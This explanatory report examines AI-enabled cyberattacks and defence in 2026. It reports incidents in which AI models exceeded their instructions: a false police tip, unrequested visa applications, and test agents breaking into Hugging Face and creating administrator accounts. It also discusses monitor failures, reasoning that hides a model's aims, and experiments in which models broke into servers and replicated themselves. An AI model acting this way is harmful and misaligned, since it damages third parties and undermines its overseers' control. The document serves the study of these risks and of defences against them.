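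Security software is an especially sensitive dependency because it needs deep access to a computer to watch everything else on it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. These were under 1% of all Windows computers, yet the crashes caused the disruption to airlines, hospitals and banks described earlier. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

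The outage was an accident, and CrowdStrike told customers how to undo it. An attacker with the same access could have erased data or stayed hidden. The outage also showed a problem with the advice to patch within hours. The damage was so widespread because customers received the update almost at once, with no chance to test it on a few machines first. Releasing software in stages limits such accidents, but when an update fixes a flaw that attackers are using, the later groups stay exposed for longer.

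Trusted access inside a company can fail in a similar way. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that Binance's AI tool was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. An AI tool with authority to act on a company's systems has access much like an employee's, and whoever takes control of the tool gains that access.

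Cryptography is the most widely shared dependency. A few mathematical methods protect most online payments and logins, and let a computer check that a software update came from its developer. If that check failed, attackers could distribute malicious software as updates. Programming mistakes are a more common danger than flaws in the mathematics. Mythos Preview found a mistake that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that identify a bank's website. It was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. A patch fixed the mistake, but only for devices that can receive patches.

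A weakness in the mathematics would be much harder to repair, because the method would have to be replaced in every product that relies on it. In the week of 30 November 2026, US officials urged organisations to switch faster to newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reported that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In their warning, the officials did not allege that anyone was using the discoveries, and too little has been published to judge how quickly an attacker could.

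In the same week, Anthropic published an attack on certain problems related to the replacement methods. An internal Claude model found the attack, which would need a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, found that it did not break the new US standards, but expected it to improve and advised organisations to continue the switch. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards. Organisations therefore have good reason to switch, but they should also make the next replacement easier, which a twenty-year-old pump controller does not allow.

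### The defenders' case

Defenders have an important advantage over attackers because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. No attacker can exploit a vulnerability that Mozilla removes before release, however many agents the attacker has. If developers can search every release thoroughly, the enormous number of vulnerabilities found in 2026 may partly reflect a backlog from decades of software that nobody had the resources to inspect properly. Anthropic expects hacking to become far less common once developers have cleared that backlog.

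Developers who know their own code can fix it quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a code-checking tool to business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was faster than patching open-source software because the companies were repairing their own programs and didn't have to wait for volunteers and a disclosure process. A repair by a large supplier such as Microsoft also protects every customer who installs it.

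Early access to restricted models gives these developers a head start, but it may be short. After the first month Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In the spring the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, said that researchers had reproduced many of the Mythos discoveries with cheap models that anyone can download. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* quotes the agency's conclusion that it was "no longer safe" to assume hostile users would lag by many months. These results may overstate what the cheap models could have done alone, because confirming a known flaw is easier than finding it, but defenders still cannot count on years of exclusive access.

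Automated repair could shorten the slowest part of the process. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install AI-written security patches before its engineers finish reviewing and testing them. Customers who do this get protection sooner but take over some of the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) describes a 2025 meeting of about 50 specialists, where one participant predicted that AI would let defenders close vulnerabilities at a speed and scale attackers could not match. Others stressed regulation, integration costs and the volume of alerts that staff already have to sort.

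Accidentally breaking a system matters much more to its owner than to an attacker. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He thinks AI-enabled attacks may grow while automated defence struggles to keep up, and wants organisations to start by automating the actions least likely to cause damage, such as advising a human. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout makes the same point about industrial and medical equipment in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warning that the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. An agent that wrongly blocks a ventilator's control system could injure a patient.

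Better design avoids much of this by removing a whole class of flaw at once. Many serious vulnerabilities come from programs that read or write memory they shouldn't access, and memory-safe programming languages check for these mistakes or prevent them. Passkeys replace passwords, which attackers can guess or steal, with a secret stored on the user's device. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports the NCSC's view that finding and patching every flaw by hand cannot keep pace, and that such technology has to be the long-term answer.

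Moving to memory-safe languages will take a long time, because organisations would have to rewrite or replace a huge amount of working software, and it will still leave gaps. Java is memory-safe, yet in November 2026 researchers disclosed a memory flaw in OpenJDK, the software that runs many Java programs. Attackers could exploit the flaw only with difficulty and on certain processors, which illustrates how good design reduces the number of flaws and makes the remaining ones harder to exploit.

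### Would good practice stop a more capable attacker?

The strongest evidence for the defenders comes from real attacks. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using teams of AI agents, but concluded that established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers relied on default or leaked passwords, poorly protected connections between programs and misconfigured cloud systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Their agents were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that this might change.

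The finding describes attackers who mostly used cheap, downloadable models and, with plenty of easy targets, had little reason to try anything harder. If every organisation fixed its passwords, some attackers would give up and others would look for a more difficult way in. The total number of successful attacks would probably fall, but so would the share of attacks that good practice prevents.

A week later AISI published a test of more capable attackers against a better-defended network. The simulated company, Zero Energy, had no planted attack route, unlike AISI's earlier ones. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated security software and a separate computer for administrators. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the target part of the network in every completed run, while the older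 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. An attacker that can do this does not depend on the owner making mistakes such as leaving a default password in place.

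But the test left out several parts of good practice. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. An important Windows protection was switched off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September onwards. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and 15 hours is a long time to go unnoticed by a competent security team. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. AISI plans a new version with stronger isolation and separate tests from outside and inside the network, which should show how much the setup mistake helped the models.

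Haigh said the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks without help, but that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also expects downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, after which an attacker would no longer have to get past OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring.

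The November finding therefore only partly applies to models like these. Good practice would still remove the easiest routes and make a capable attacker slower and easier to detect, but there is no good reason to expect it to stop nearly all of their attacks. Defence would depend much more on detecting intruders while they work.

### Banks, small utilities and hospitals

The balance also depends on who is defending. A large bank can employ people to watch its network at night, test patches on spare machines and pay for AI tools to search its own software. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A small water company probably buys its control software from a supplier, cannot read the code, and may have only one technician, who also looks after the office equipment. The NCSC tells both to patch within hours, which is much harder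 for the water company.

Suppose the bank takes one day on average to install a patch, the water company takes 60, and installation times again follow an exponential distribution. If an exploit appears on day 3, about 5% of the bank's systems and 95% of the water company's are still unpatched. These figures are invented, but the NCSC expects a gap of this kind. It judges that well-resourced organisations will gain most from AI-assisted defence, and that those with old technology and little money will fall behind and become more attractive targets.

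Market incentives make the gap harder to close. Participants in the 2025 meeting observed that a company pays the whole cost of better security while much of the benefit goes to others. A hospital that replaces old computers has less to spend on patients this year, even if an attack would cost its whole region far more. Government help is small. The UK's new £2.4 million fund for smaller businesses pays three-quarters of the price of a basic security certificate, which would do little for a utility that needs new control equipment.

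Small organisations could instead hand more of the work to suppliers. A cloud provider can patch a service once for all its customers, and techUK suggests AI could bring advanced protection to organisations that could never afford it before. For many hospitals, this would be an improvement on old servers that nobody has time to maintain. But they would then depend on the supplier's defences as well as their own, as Optimizely's 178 affected customers did.

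## Why detection and emergency decisions may come too late

An intruder that gets past an organisation's defences can carry on until somebody stops it. To stop it, people usually have to notice unusual activity, confirm that it is an attack and not a fault, identify the attacker, choose a response and carry it out. These steps can overlap, and a company can often block an intruder without knowing who it is. But most of the steps depend on people, who have to sleep, hold meetings and ask for permission, while AI agents can work through the night.

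The cost of a delay depends on how fast the attack spreads. Suppose the number of computers an attacker controls doubles every d hours. A delay of T hours then multiplies that number by:

2^(T/d)

If the number of compromised computers doubles every six hours, as assumed here, a delay of one hour increases it by 12%, one day multiplies it by 16, and two and a half days multiplies it by about 1,000. The July swarm was active inside Hugging Face's systems for roughly two and a half days, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. That swarm was attacking one company and did not grow nearly this fast, and any attacker eventually runs out of vulnerable computers. But when an attack does spread this way, saving days matters far more than saving minutes, and the longest delays in the 2026 incidents came before anyone had noticed a problem.

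### Activity that nobody noticed

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, it had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its cheaper models, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description.

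Anthropic discovered its AI model's false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the police as calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic contacted them.

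A test model had also sent the US State Department 19 visa applications in August and one in May, none of which the department processed. After these disclosures, the White House began requiring AI companies to notify the organisations affected by such incidents. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the news coverage did not specify how officials would check compliance or what penalties they could impose. In the Philadelphia case, the requirement could shorten the nine days between discovery and notification, but not the 72 days before discovery.

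The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* quotes Anthropic's view that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". One odd form is easy to miss, but a hospital would notice within minutes if its computers stopped working. The 72 days are therefore weak evidence of how long a destructive attack could continue. They are more relevant to the preparation for such an attack, when an intruder collects passwords and creates ways to return but has not yet broken anything.

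Anthropic also took a long time to notice the break-ins at three companies during its tests. It dates the earliest to April, but began reviewing its records only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that same day, within hours of looking at the records, so nearly all the delay came before the review.

Searching for these cases takes a lot of work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched 481 million records of model activity and found four cases of this kind. Suppose an automatic filter wrongly flagged one record in 10,000. That would produce about 48,000 false alarms, and one person spending half an hour on each would need about twelve years of full-time work to review them. A company can set the filter to flag fewer records, but it will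 then miss more real cases.

Existing monitors already miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran the monitoring it used with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each check had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack, ten checks would miss only about one attack in a thousand. The real checks kept missing the same 20 attacks, so repeating them did little to help.

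### A warning that did not stop the test

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to a scan of the company's research network. OpenAI says responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test, in which agents were using a shared software store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the store offline only after the agents overloaded it and caused an outage on 4 July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

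Staff had noticed the problem and understood much of it in time. The failure was in deciding how to respond, perhaps because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so strange behaviour can look like part of the exercise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

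People can also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack. The outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and several other organisations in November 2026 seem to have had mundane causes. At a Senate hearing on 19 November, Senator Elissa Slotkin cited these disruptions while warning about increasingly sophisticated cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Responders who treated every outage as an attack would spend much of their time investigating ordinary faults.

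After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI took the most urgent measures within hours. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI owned or rented the machines and could turn them off without outside permission. Responders would have neither advantage if they had to find copies on thousands of other people's computers.

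Acting before the investigation is complete saves some of this time. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it described as Chinese state-backed, using Claude to do most of the work in an attack on about 30 organisations. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that the AI made thousands of requests at the attack's peak, often several a second, and that Anthropic took ten days to map the operation. Anthropic closed the hackers' accounts as it found them instead of waiting until it had mapped the whole operation. But a company can do this only while the attacker is using its service.

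### Finding out who is responsible

Hugging Face shut out the agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached its data. The two companies did not realise the agents were OpenAI's until 20 July. Attribution therefore took a week, even though OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face, which a criminal group or a hostile government would not have done, and was willing to compare records.

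The delay did Hugging Face little harm because it had already regained control. Delay is more serious for a government deciding whether another country has attacked it. RAND, an American research organisation, studied this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, players acted as the US president's most senior security officials and had to recommend a response to a cyberattack.

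At the start of the exercise, an attack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Disruptions had occurred across the country and similar attacks were reported abroad, but there was no clear culprit. The second half was set a week later. Players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, so nobody knew what they were trying to achieve.

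The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

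Players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. A wrong guess in the first few days might rule out the right response later. They therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending essential services and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

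Besides struggling to attribute the attacks, players could not establish whether more were coming, which equipment was most at risk or how to shut down the dangerous systems without shutting down everything. In all four runs they questioned whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of a machine, in case an attacker had taken over its software. Players in one run pointed out that rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to organise a response.

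A role-play can usefully expose missing plans and conflicts between reasonable responses, such as the conflict over China, but it cannot show how likely such an attack is. Many players feared that an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but they were reacting to a story in which the agents had already spread worldwide. RAND also wrote the one-week wait for attribution into the story. Hugging Face happened to wait the same length of time, though that investigation involved two cooperative companies and no deaths.

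The choice of players also matters, because only 17 of the 50 were current or former government officials. One group had a single official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Officials in a real crisis could question intelligence agencies and would have more than two hours to think, but they would also face political pressure and the consequences of being wrong.

Players also wanted to know whether an attack by an AI was deliberate or accidental. Establishing that may take even longer than finding the owner. In July, Anthropic first attributed the break-ins during its tests to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic's later investigation also found faults in the models, which had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to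 finish a task. Anthropic could study its own models and their written reasoning, but a government under attack might not be able to.

### More reports and fewer staff

A government also has to work out whether many separate incidents belong to one attack. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received fewer than 200 reports of data breaches a month from April to June 2026. The number rose to 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September, according to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*. In the first 16 days of October the commission received 830, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day from April to June.

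AI tools probably helped attackers in many of these cases, according to *Double Trouble*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com. Several of the 830 reports may come from the same attack, because one break-in at a supplier can affect many customers. For example, The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* reports that an attack on the cloud provider IDC Frontier disabled services for 495 businesses and public bodies. Specialists told the newspaper that most of the attackers wanted money, and one said there was no evidence of direct involvement by a foreign state.

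Breach reports may arrive too late to guide emergency decisions. Japanese companies have three to five days to report a breach after they discover it, so an attack that began on a Friday night could run all weekend before the first report was due. The government published the October figures on the 30th, two weeks after the period they covered. These delays are reasonable for a regulator that protects personal data, but officials deciding whether to disconnect networks would need much faster information. The commission's count also leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, two of the industries those officials would most want to know about.

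In the United States, CISA is supposed to help defenders recognise attacks sooner by warning utilities, states and companies. It lost about a third of its staff after January 2025, and according to figures cited at the November Senate hearing, it had nearly 1,000 fewer people than before. The government's budget proposal for 2027 would cut about 867 more positions. Yet on 25 November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people in essential roles, expected to hire over 400 more and had waived its usual hiring limits. MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* notes that the announcement did not give the effect on total staff numbers.

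New staff will not help immediately. About 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. The article also cites an internal memo reporting that nearly all of CISA's senior officials had left, and it will be harder to replace their experience than to fill their positions.

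Staff numbers are a crude measure of how quickly an agency responds. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that members of Congress asked government auditors in August to find out how staffing cuts had affected CISA, because so little was known. Despite the cuts, the agency identified a threat to water systems in July and briefed the states about it. Responding to several large attacks at once would be harder, because it would require the same specialists in the same few hours.

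### Stopping first and asking afterwards

In June responders needed a reason to stop the test, but OpenAI has since changed its rules so that a serious warning normally leads to a stop. Its automated monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, at any hour in the most severe cases. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The June alert would fall under this rule today if it counted as severe.

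An hour is still long enough for a swarm to take about 160 recorded actions at the average pace of the July attack. But it is much shorter than the 15.4 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to take over AISI's simulated company, and far shorter than 72 days.

OpenAI says this monitoring would have warned staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, because the monitoring reads the agents' written reasoning, where they discussed their plans at length. But the incident is a favourable test, since OpenAI used lessons from it to improve its detection of that kind of behaviour. A new kind of attack might be harder to recognise. Fortune also notes research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI says it has designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their aims.

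These rules apply only to OpenAI's own systems. No monitoring team watches a criminal who runs a downloaded model, so the victim has to notice the attack from its effects. A small water company with one technician could adopt the same 30-minute rule, but would need someone available at all hours to follow it.

Automatic response removes that wait. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person. OpenAI is building tools to end tests when staff do not answer an alert, and told Congress in September that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, according to Digital Trends.

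The case for automation is strongest when a mistake does little harm. A developer that wrongly ends a test loses some computing time and can start again. Automatic systems with wider powers can cause more trouble, even without an attacker. OpenAI said a half-hour disruption to its services resulted from an interaction between automated systems that manage computing capacity, after a protective breaker had paused some of their operations.

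An attacker could also set off a false alarm. If a security system cuts off any account that behaves like a rogue agent, someone who has stolen a hospital's password could imitate that behaviour and get the hospital disconnected. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch for AI agents that can halt anything from a single request to a whole company's account. An attacker gains more by triggering a wider shutdown. Repeated false alarms could lead staff to turn the system off before the real attack begins.

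Requiring two independent alarms before a large automatic stop would prevent most accidental stops. If each alarm goes off in 1% of harmless cases, both will go off in only 0.01%. But if each detects 80% of real attacks, both will detect only 64%, and an attacker who can silence either alarm can prevent the stop.

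## Whether AI agents could keep running on stolen computers

OpenAI could switch off the agents in July because they ran on machines that it owned or rented. A swarm would be much harder to shut down if it had moved to hardware whose owners did not know it was there. The hardware it would need depends on whether it aimed to disrupt the internet, control many devices on it or keep capable models running there.

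A worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, can cause disruption just by spreading. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes one that infected at least 75,000 computers in January 2003. Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but its copies sent out so much traffic looking for new computers to infect that cash machines failed and airlines cancelled flights.

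An attacker can control many devices with a small program and a common flaw. Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet, infected more than two million devices, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*. But neither Slammer nor Kimwolf had to run an AI model on its victims' machines. A population of capable models needs specialised chips, a lot of memory and steady power, and it has to keep access to them after the owners start looking for intruders.

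### How fast a worm grows

Researchers model worms in the same way as epidemics. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived their model from the spread of an earlier worm, Code Red, in July 2001. In its simplest form the equation is:

di/dt = βi(1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, t is time, and di/dt is how fast that share is rising. β is the number of new victims that one infected computer finds per unit of time while almost all the vulnerable computers are still uninfected. Growth speeds up as i rises, because more computers are searching for victims. It slows as 1 − i shrinks, because more of the attempts reach computers that are already infected. Early on, the number of infected computers doubles every (ln 2)/β units of time.

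Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of about 8.5 seconds for Slammer, which gives a β of about 0.08 per second. If the worm began on one of 75,000 vulnerable computers, the equation predicts that it would reach half of them in 2.3 minutes and 90% in 2.7. The real worm passed 90% within ten minutes. It spread more slowly than predicted because its own traffic clogged the networks. Many network operators were blocking that traffic within an hour, but by then Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable computer.

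Worms spread at very different speeds. Code Red took about 37 minutes to double, partly because it had to wait for an answer from each computer it contacted. Slammer tried internet addresses at random, so it would have taken longer to find rarer targets. A worm that needs computers with unusual hardware would be slowed for the same reason. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), a journal article by the same team, estimates that a worm similar to Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 vulnerable computers in under an hour.

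### Why copies of a model spread more slowly

The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could break into servers and install working models there. The largest model they copied had about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes.

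Planning attacks with a language model also takes time. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm, built at the University of Toronto, that used a language model to plan a separate attack on each computer. According to Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori creano un worm AI che infetta tutti i dispositivi*, the worm took five days to infect half the devices on a 33-machine test network because each attack required hundreds of calls to the model. If it started from one machine and roughly followed the logistic equation, the number of infected machines doubled about once a day, while the Slammer worm spread some ten thousand times faster.

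To be a suitable target, a computer must also be able to run the model. If 100,000 computers share a flaw but only 1% have enough compute, an ordinary worm could infect all 100,000, while complete copies of the model could run on only 1,000. The equation would then describe growth within those 1,000 machines, and β would be lower because most successful break-ins would reach hardware that was too weak.

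Slow growth gives owners time to fight back. If they remove copies at rate γ, and cleaned machines can be infected again, the equation becomes:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

A small population now grows only if β is larger than γ, and it levels off at a share of 1 − γ/β of the suitable machines. A daily doubling implies a β of about 0.7 per day. If owners take ten days on average to find and remove a copy, γ is 0.1 per day and the worm ends up on about 86% of the suitable machines. It dies out if they take less than about a day and a half.

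Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time companies take to detect an intruder, so it is a realistic starting point. Faster detection could therefore end an outbreak of this kind, though it would not have affected Slammer's spread. It also helps if owners fix the flaw when they clean a machine, although an agent that plans each attack separately may find another.

### The hardware sum

The memory needed for a model's weights is the number of parameters, which are the individual numbers in the weights, multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Dividing that by the memory on one chip and rounding up gives the number of chips needed to hold the weights.

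The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding them requires 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). The model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

| Model | Size of weights | 80 GB chips for weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each (assumed) | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each (assumed) | 1,000 GB | 13 |
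| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each (assumed) | 500 GB | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, tested by Air and colleagues | about 119 GB | 2 |
| 27 billion parameters, 1 byte each (assumed) | 27 GB | 1 |

A trillion parameters is a reasonable size for a strong model. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion and takes up more than a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Storing each parameter in fewer bytes reduces the number of chips needed but can make the model less accurate.

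Many agents can share one copy of the model running on 13 chips, so a thousand agents would not need a thousand sets of chips. A large swarm on a single copy would be slow, however, because the agents would have to split its running time. Several copies in different places would reduce that delay and protect the swarm against the loss of any one copy.

Money is a weak constraint on a well-funded attacker. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting two high-end 80-gigabyte chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, renting 13 chips for a year would cost between about $280,000 and $460,000, a tiny fraction of the $6.3 billion that hackers stole from Binance in October 2026. But a cloud company can turn off a rented server as soon as it learns what the customer is doing. A rogue AI would also have to obtain the money and an identity that the company accepts.

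### Why home computers are a poor substitute

An attacker without data-centre chips could split a model between many ordinary devices. Anthropic tried this in research it published on 12 October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, together ran the model Gemma4-26B-A4B at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At that speed, a thousand tokens take 43 minutes. If an attack needed 300 calls to the model and each produced 300 tokens, the boxes would spend more than two and a half days just writing the text.

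Adding boxes does not solve the problem. A model split across several boxes usually produces each token in stages, and each box has to wait for the previous one's result. Chips in a data centre exchange these results over very fast links, while boxes in different homes would have to use household internet connections.

Home devices also go offline when people turn them off. If each could spare 2 gigabytes of memory, the trillion-parameter model in the calculation above would need 500 of them. If each was available 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 500 would be available together only 0.7% of the time. Storing each piece of the model on three devices would make the whole model available more than 99.9% of the time, but it would take 1,500 devices and the model would be just as slow.

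A good gaming computer is more useful, because it can hold a small model by itself. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that models of up to about 40 billion parameters can fit on the best consumer graphics cards. In their tests, two of the models that copied themselves were below that limit. So the case against pooled home computers is much stronger for the largest models than for small ones.

### Getting by with fewer strong machines

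The Toronto worm avoided the shortage by dividing the work. It used a downloadable model that fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, and installed it on captured computers that had a suitable chip. Weaker devices, such as internet-connected gadgets, sent queries to those computers and acted on the answers. If one of those computers failed, the weaker devices switched to another.

A swarm could also direct a very large botnet from a handful of powerful servers, either stolen or rented. The servers would do the planning, while most of the botnet's devices would run only a small program, as in Kimwolf. This is probably the way to combine wide reach with a capable model that takes the fewest resources, but defenders would only have to find those few servers to stop the planning.

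Agents could also use models that someone else runs. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes an AI that steals customers' login details and runs on their accounts with commercial AI providers. Such an AI would not have to move a huge file of weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, distinguishes copying a model's weights from copying an agent's "personality", which takes far less work. In either case, the model's provider can notice the activity and close the account, so the agents would need a steady supply of new accounts or a provider that ignored the activity.

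### From a theoretical threat to working copies

METR introduced the "rogue replication threat model" in 2024, according to Air and colleagues. This threat model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. AISI then divided the problem into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new hardware and staying there for a long time. In 2025 AISI tested five leading models on 86 tasks of this kind. It found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many individual steps and were improving quickly.

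The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, reached a similar conclusion in February. Models had shown they could persist despite attempts to shut them down, but only in certain laboratory settings. They could not reliably complete important steps, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require. Bengio and colleagues judged that these demonstrations still fell far short of robust persistence.

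Later experiments narrowed part of that gap. Air and colleagues showed in May 2026 that models could steal servers, and an agent that does so does not have to pass a cloud company's identity check. The best downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, broke into a test server and installed a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so the testers asked it to install a Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier.

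The copies could also copy themselves. Starting from one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes and needed no human help. The testers then stopped it.

These were very easy targets. Each server had one simple flaw, no defences and a password stored where the agent could find it, and the testers told the agent which server to attack. The testers think finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less impressive results on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

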